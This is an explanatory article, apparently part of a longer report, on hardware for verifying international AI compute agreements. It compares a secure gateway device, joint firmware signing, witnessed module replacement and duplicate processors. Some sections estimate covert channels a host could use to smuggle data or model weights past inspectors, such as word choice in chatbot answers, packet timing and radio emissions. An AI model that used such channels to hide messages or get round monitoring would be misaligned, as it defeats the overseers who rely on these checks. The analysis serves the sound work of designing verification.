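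The inspectors also have to avoid blaming the wrong party. Treitz notes that unless the connection is authenticated, a network attacker could replay an old message from an honest log and make its operator look guilty. A rival could do the same with an old attestation from a recorder. The inspectors should therefore accept only signed answers to their own nonces, and give the host copies so that it can challenge them.

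Some disagreements make it clearer who or what is at fault. If the same operator signed two conflicting roots, the operator or someone else with its key created a second history. If the installation log contains a bitstream with no matching approval, either the loader failed or someone has compromised it, and every recorder with the same loader needs checking. If the approval log contains a repair that the host has not installed, the inspectors only need to ask why and, if the deadline has passed, refer the matter to the governments.

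## Can a design avoid the need for joint authorization?

States need joint authorization because they all rely on the same circuit in the same recorder. If each side relied only on chips it had supplied, it could load whatever it liked into them, as long as the other side could check the results.

Cankaya and colleagues proposed the strongest design of this kind, the Secure Gateway Device. The host and the inspecting side would each contribute processors, and neither would have to trust the other's.

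### One packet's path through the gateway

The design depends on optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that two receivers get the same signal. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* explains that a splitter is either two strands of glass fused together or a small piece of etched glass. It has no transistors or firmware, so nobody can reconfigure it, and inspectors can examine it far more easily than a chip. Optical isolators let light through in only one direction, so a party that receives a copy cannot send anything back.

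The gateway also needs random numbers that neither side controls. Some packet header fields, such as the starting number of a TCP connection, must be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack the connection. But whoever picked the numbers could hide messages in them, so the two sides use a coin-flip protocol. Each side's device picks a number and sends the other a hash of it. After both hashes arrive, the devices reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit with exclusive-or. If the host's device picks 1011 and the inspecting side's picks 0110, the result is 1101. Neither device can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as one of them follows the protocol. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk so that no packet has to wait for a coin flip, and they use them in strict order.

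Suppose a chatbot's answer leaves the data centre in a packet:

1. The packet reaches the gateway from the servers, before the host encrypts it for the internet.
2. A processor called the active warden overwrites the header fields that could carry a hidden message. It sets the padding to zero and takes port numbers and TCP starting numbers from the coin-flip list.
3. The warden holds the packet briefly, for example for 10 milliseconds, and sends it out on a fixed schedule. Because it generates new light, it also removes any message hidden in the wavelength or polarisation of the old light.
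4. Splitters give both sides a copy, so each can check that the warden used the right values.
5. The inspecting side's hash processor hashes the packet's contents together with those of the other packets in the same group. The packet itself continues to the customer.
6. The hash passes through a re-timer that the host controls, which removes any message hidden in its timing, and travels to the inspecting side on a separate fibre. Splitters let the host recompute the hash and let the inspecting side check that the re-timer did not change it.

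### What each side could change alone

This arrangement suggests a different rule for updates, in which each side may reconfigure its own part because the other can check that part's output.

| Part | Who could change it | How the other side is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip devices | Each side, its own | One honest device is enough to make the result random |
| Active warden | Whichever side supplies it | Both sides compare its output with the agreed values |
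| Hash processor | Inspecting side | The host recomputes every hash |
| Re-timer for the hashes | Host | The inspecting side compares the hashes before and after |
| Splitters and isolators | Nobody, except by replacing them | Both sides inspect the glass |

Suppose again that the recorder misreads a new kind of packet. Under joint signing, engineers would have to submit the repair to every approver and wait for review, but with the gateway the inspecting side could reload its own hash processor the same day. It would not have to show the host the new bitstream or describe the flaw, which avoids the risk of revealing a weakness to a state before that state has agreed to the repair.

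The host is safe only if it checks the hashes before they reach the inspecting side. A splitter copies the light but does not stop the original, so a doctored hash processor could send a 32-byte encryption key in place of a hash, and the host would discover this only afterwards. To prevent this, the host could program its re-timer to hold each hash until the host's own computer had produced the same one. If the host held back a correct hash, the inspecting side would notice that it was missing.

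The check works because a given input has only one correct hash, which the host can recompute. A signature can contain a random value that the host could not recompute. The inspecting side's processors also receive the host's unencrypted traffic, so everything they send out, including an alarm about the warden, has to leave on a fibre that the host can monitor.

Mutual observation helps the inspecting side less. If its new circuit accidentally skips some packets, the host will notice first, because it compares every hash with its own records. A host that wanted to cheat would exploit the gap without reporting it. The inspecting side therefore has to test its own circuit thoroughly. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could run the same computation on devices from different suppliers to expose a backdoor. A second hash processor would also reveal skipped packets, unless both circuits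 had the same fault.

The design has only two sides, while the earlier example has host A and three other approvers (B, C and I). These three could jointly sign the hash processor's bitstream without A. Alternatively, each could install its own processor, but then the splitters would have to divide the light among more receivers. A would also have to watch three foreign devices instead of one. Either way, A would no longer need a vote on the hash processor's circuit, which would remove the hardest dispute.

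### What the two sides must still agree on

The host can recompute a hash only if it knows exactly what went into it. Both sides therefore have to follow one specification, which would cover at least:

- the packet format, including which header fields the warden overwrites and with what
- the hashing boundary, which is the number of packets in each hash
- the timing rules, including how long the warden holds packets and in what order it sends those from different connections
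- the hash function and the coin-flip protocol
- how much unpredictable information, such as chip temperatures, the host may send out

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If two answers have 120 and 70 tokens, the first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the inspecting side reduced the boundary to 100 packets on its own, the next hash would differ from the host's, and the host's re-timer could block it. If both sides agreed to the change, they would have to switch at the same packet.

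So the parties would still need joint authorization, but for the specification instead of the bitstream. People can read a specification, unlike a bitstream. The parties would not need a loader that counts their votes, because if one side broke the rules, its hashes would not match. But either side could still refuse a change to the specification, for example to keep a setting that favoured it.

### What observation cannot catch

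The host may still be able to smuggle information out in traffic that follows all the rules. Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much could escape from a data centre with 200,000 AI chips running at full capacity. Their estimate for packet counts covers a single 100-gigabit link instead. The last column follows from their figures.

| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Time to send a one-terabyte model |
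|---|---|---|
| Choice of words in AI answers | 40 megabits a second | 2.3 days |
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | 19 bits per window | About 130 years |
| Answers cut short by pretended breakdowns | About 1,000 bits a day | About 20 million years |

The first channel exists because inspectors would check a chatbot's answers by running the model again, and tiny rounding differences can change the result. The check therefore has to tolerate small deviations, so the host can hide about 0.1 bits per token in its choice among acceptable words. Software that gives exactly the same result each time would close the channel. Cankaya and colleagues point to programs DeepSeek released in 2026 that do this for a leading model with apparently little loss of speed.

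The host could also signal a lot of information through the order of packets from different connections, so the warden would have to fix that order and the number of packets per connection. The host could then signal only by opening and closing connections.

Cankaya calculates that smuggling out a thousandth of the text produced by a 100,000-chip cluster would require 1.6 to 3.2 megabits a second. The choice of words in that cluster's answers could carry about 10 megabits a second, at 0.1 bits per token. So the gateway would not yet stop a determined host from using its data centre for secret work. A jointly signed recorder would have the same weakness, because rules about who may update it don't affect the host's ability to hide messages in the answers themselves.

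The gateway also does not restrict hidden messages coming in. Customers' questions can contain almost anything, and rewriting them might make the answers worse. The host could therefore order secret work inside the data centre, and the gateway would only limit how much of the result could leave through it. It cannot detect data leaving the building by other routes. In laboratory tests that Cankaya cites, radio signals from a computer's memory carried about 1,000 bits a second over three metres, so the inspecting side would also have to monitor the site.

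### What the gateway would cost

The hashing circuits need about 66,000 lookup tables, or 13 percent of a mid-range FPGA. Cankaya allows another 5 to 10 percent for reading packet headers, which keeps the total below a quarter. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the warden also needs about 200 bytes of memory for each open connection.

Cankaya's estimate of $885,000 for a large site assumes about one FPGA per recording point. The gateway needs several processors at each point, but even five times as much equipment would cost about $4.4 million, less than 0.05 percent of the data centre's cost.

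Storage could cost more. In a worst case with one token per packet and one packet per hash, a data centre with 100,000 AI chips would produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year. The host would also have to keep 1,260 petabytes of original data, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. Hashing 100 packets together would cut the hashes to 2 petabytes a year.

These are only estimates on paper, and Cankaya and colleagues say the design still needs physical tests and attempts by security specialists to break it. Other engineers have built active wardens that handle 100 gigabits a second, but those were designed for owners who trust their own device. A good first test would need only one AI server, one FPGA gateway and one checking server.

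A gateway that all traffic must pass through could also cause an expensive outage if it failed. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 AI chips might earn $100,000 a day from answering customers. At that rate, an outage at a 200,000-chip site would cost about $78 million a day. The warden's supplier could cause such an outage, although the splitters would show packets going in and none coming out.

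### Fixed logic and witnessed replacement

The parties could instead use logic that nobody can change, such as an antifuse FPGA, and replace the chip when they need an update. The recorder would need no update keys, so there would be none to steal and no update signatures to forge with a quantum computer. If the inspectors took the old chips away, the host also could not return to an old version.

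Replacing hardware instead of updating it is realistic only for separate, inexpensive devices. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing the 150 FPGAs in Cankaya's estimate would cost $750,000 at $5,000 each.

Plug-in modules would make the work easier. Petrie and Aarne describe a standard server module for management and security that operators can replace without changing the main circuit board. It is poorly placed for recording, because the main traffic does not pass through it and an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. A treaty recorder could instead be a replaceable, sealed cartridge on the network cable.

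Both sides would have to watch the new modules from manufacture to installation on the cable. Cankaya warns that the inspecting side might slip impostor devices in among the approved ones, and recommends constant surveillance of the devices, including during transport. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends staff from each major bloc at every production site, tamper-evident packaging, and random allocation of finished devices. Random allocation would make it hard for a saboteur to get a doctored module onto a particular cable.

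A team that replaced and sealed one recorder an hour would need about 19 eight-hour days for a site with 150 of them. That might be acceptable once a year, but monthly updates would be close to a permanent inspection. Urgent repairs would have to wait for people to travel. The advantage is that an attacker would have to tamper with modules one at a time, whereas a single malicious bitstream with valid signatures could reach every recorder.

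Witnessed replacement does not remove the need for joint authorization either. Both sides still have to review the new logic before anyone makes it permanent, and either can block the update by staying away, though the other side would see it if a host refused to admit the inspectors.

### Two processors that must agree

A recorder could also contain one processor from each rival bloc and release a result only if the two outputs matched, as *International Security Applications* proposes for FlexHEG. States outside both blocs could rely on the device too, as long as they did not expect the blocs to conspire.

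Each bloc could repair its own processor freely as long as the output stayed the same. If the output changed, both blocs would have to switch together, so the specification would again need joint approval.

A component also has to compare the two processors' outputs, and whoever controlled it could defeat both processors. The parties would therefore need an enclosure that both trusted, or nested enclosures made by different blocs. The gateway avoids this problem because each side compares the hashes on its own equipment.

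Either bloc could also sabotage the device by producing a wrong result. A FlexHEG device would lock in response, but a recorder could just note the mismatch. It should not send out the two conflicting hashes, because a dishonest processor could output a secret in place of its hash.

In *A Touch of Evil* (2017), Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues provide laboratory evidence that a system can stay secure even if some of its chips are compromised. They built a board with 120 commercial security chips, which divide a key and sign jointly, much as in FROST. The key is safe if at least one chip in a signing group is uncompromised. If each of k chips has an independent chance p of being compromised, the key is safe with probability 1 − p^k. With a 10 percent risk per chip, a group of three would protect the key with 99.9 percent probability. But a compromised chip can also stop working and block the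 group's signature, and a group of three would have a 27 percent chance of containing at least one compromised chip.

The experiment supports using several suppliers to protect a recorder's keys. It provides less evidence about updates, because Mavroudis and colleagues assume that a trusted developer writes and signs the software for all the chips, and rival states have no developer they all trust.

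### How the designs compare with joint signing

The table assumes a device that only records traffic.

| | Joint signing | Secure Gateway Device | Witnessed replacement | Duplicate processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair speed | About a month with a full review | Possibly a day for one side's circuit, longer for shared rules | Review plus weeks of site visits | Fast if the output stays the same, otherwise both blocs must switch together |
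| Who can sabotage it | Enough approvers together, or anyone who hides a fault in an approved file | Whichever side supplies the warden | Anyone who doctors the modules or their design | Either bloc, by forcing a mismatch |
| Who can leak secrets | Anyone who hides a function in an approved file | The inspecting side, unless the host checks each hash before release | Anyone who doctors the modules or their design | Both blocs together, or one through timing |
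| Cost | One set of hardware, plus reviews and key storage | Several times the hardware, still small beside the data centre | New modules and inspectors for every update | About twice the processors, plus a shared enclosure |
| If talks fail | The old version continues, or expires if the rules say so | The old rules continue, and each side can still repair its own part | The old logic continues with its flaws | The old rules continue while the outputs match |

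The gateway's advantage is clearest during a political dispute. Under joint signing, an argument about a training cap could delay an unrelated repair, because the same governments have to sign both changes. With the gateway, the inspecting side could repair its hash processor while the argument continued. But engineers already use joint signing for software, and nobody has yet built the gateway.

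The gateway's advantage largely disappears if the device has to enforce rules as well as record traffic. Two sides can compare hashes on their own equipment and argue about a mismatch later, but an AI chip has to run or refuse a computation immediately, and both sides would have to trust whatever makes that decision. For FlexHEG, the parties would therefore still need joint signing or a trusted way to compare two processors.
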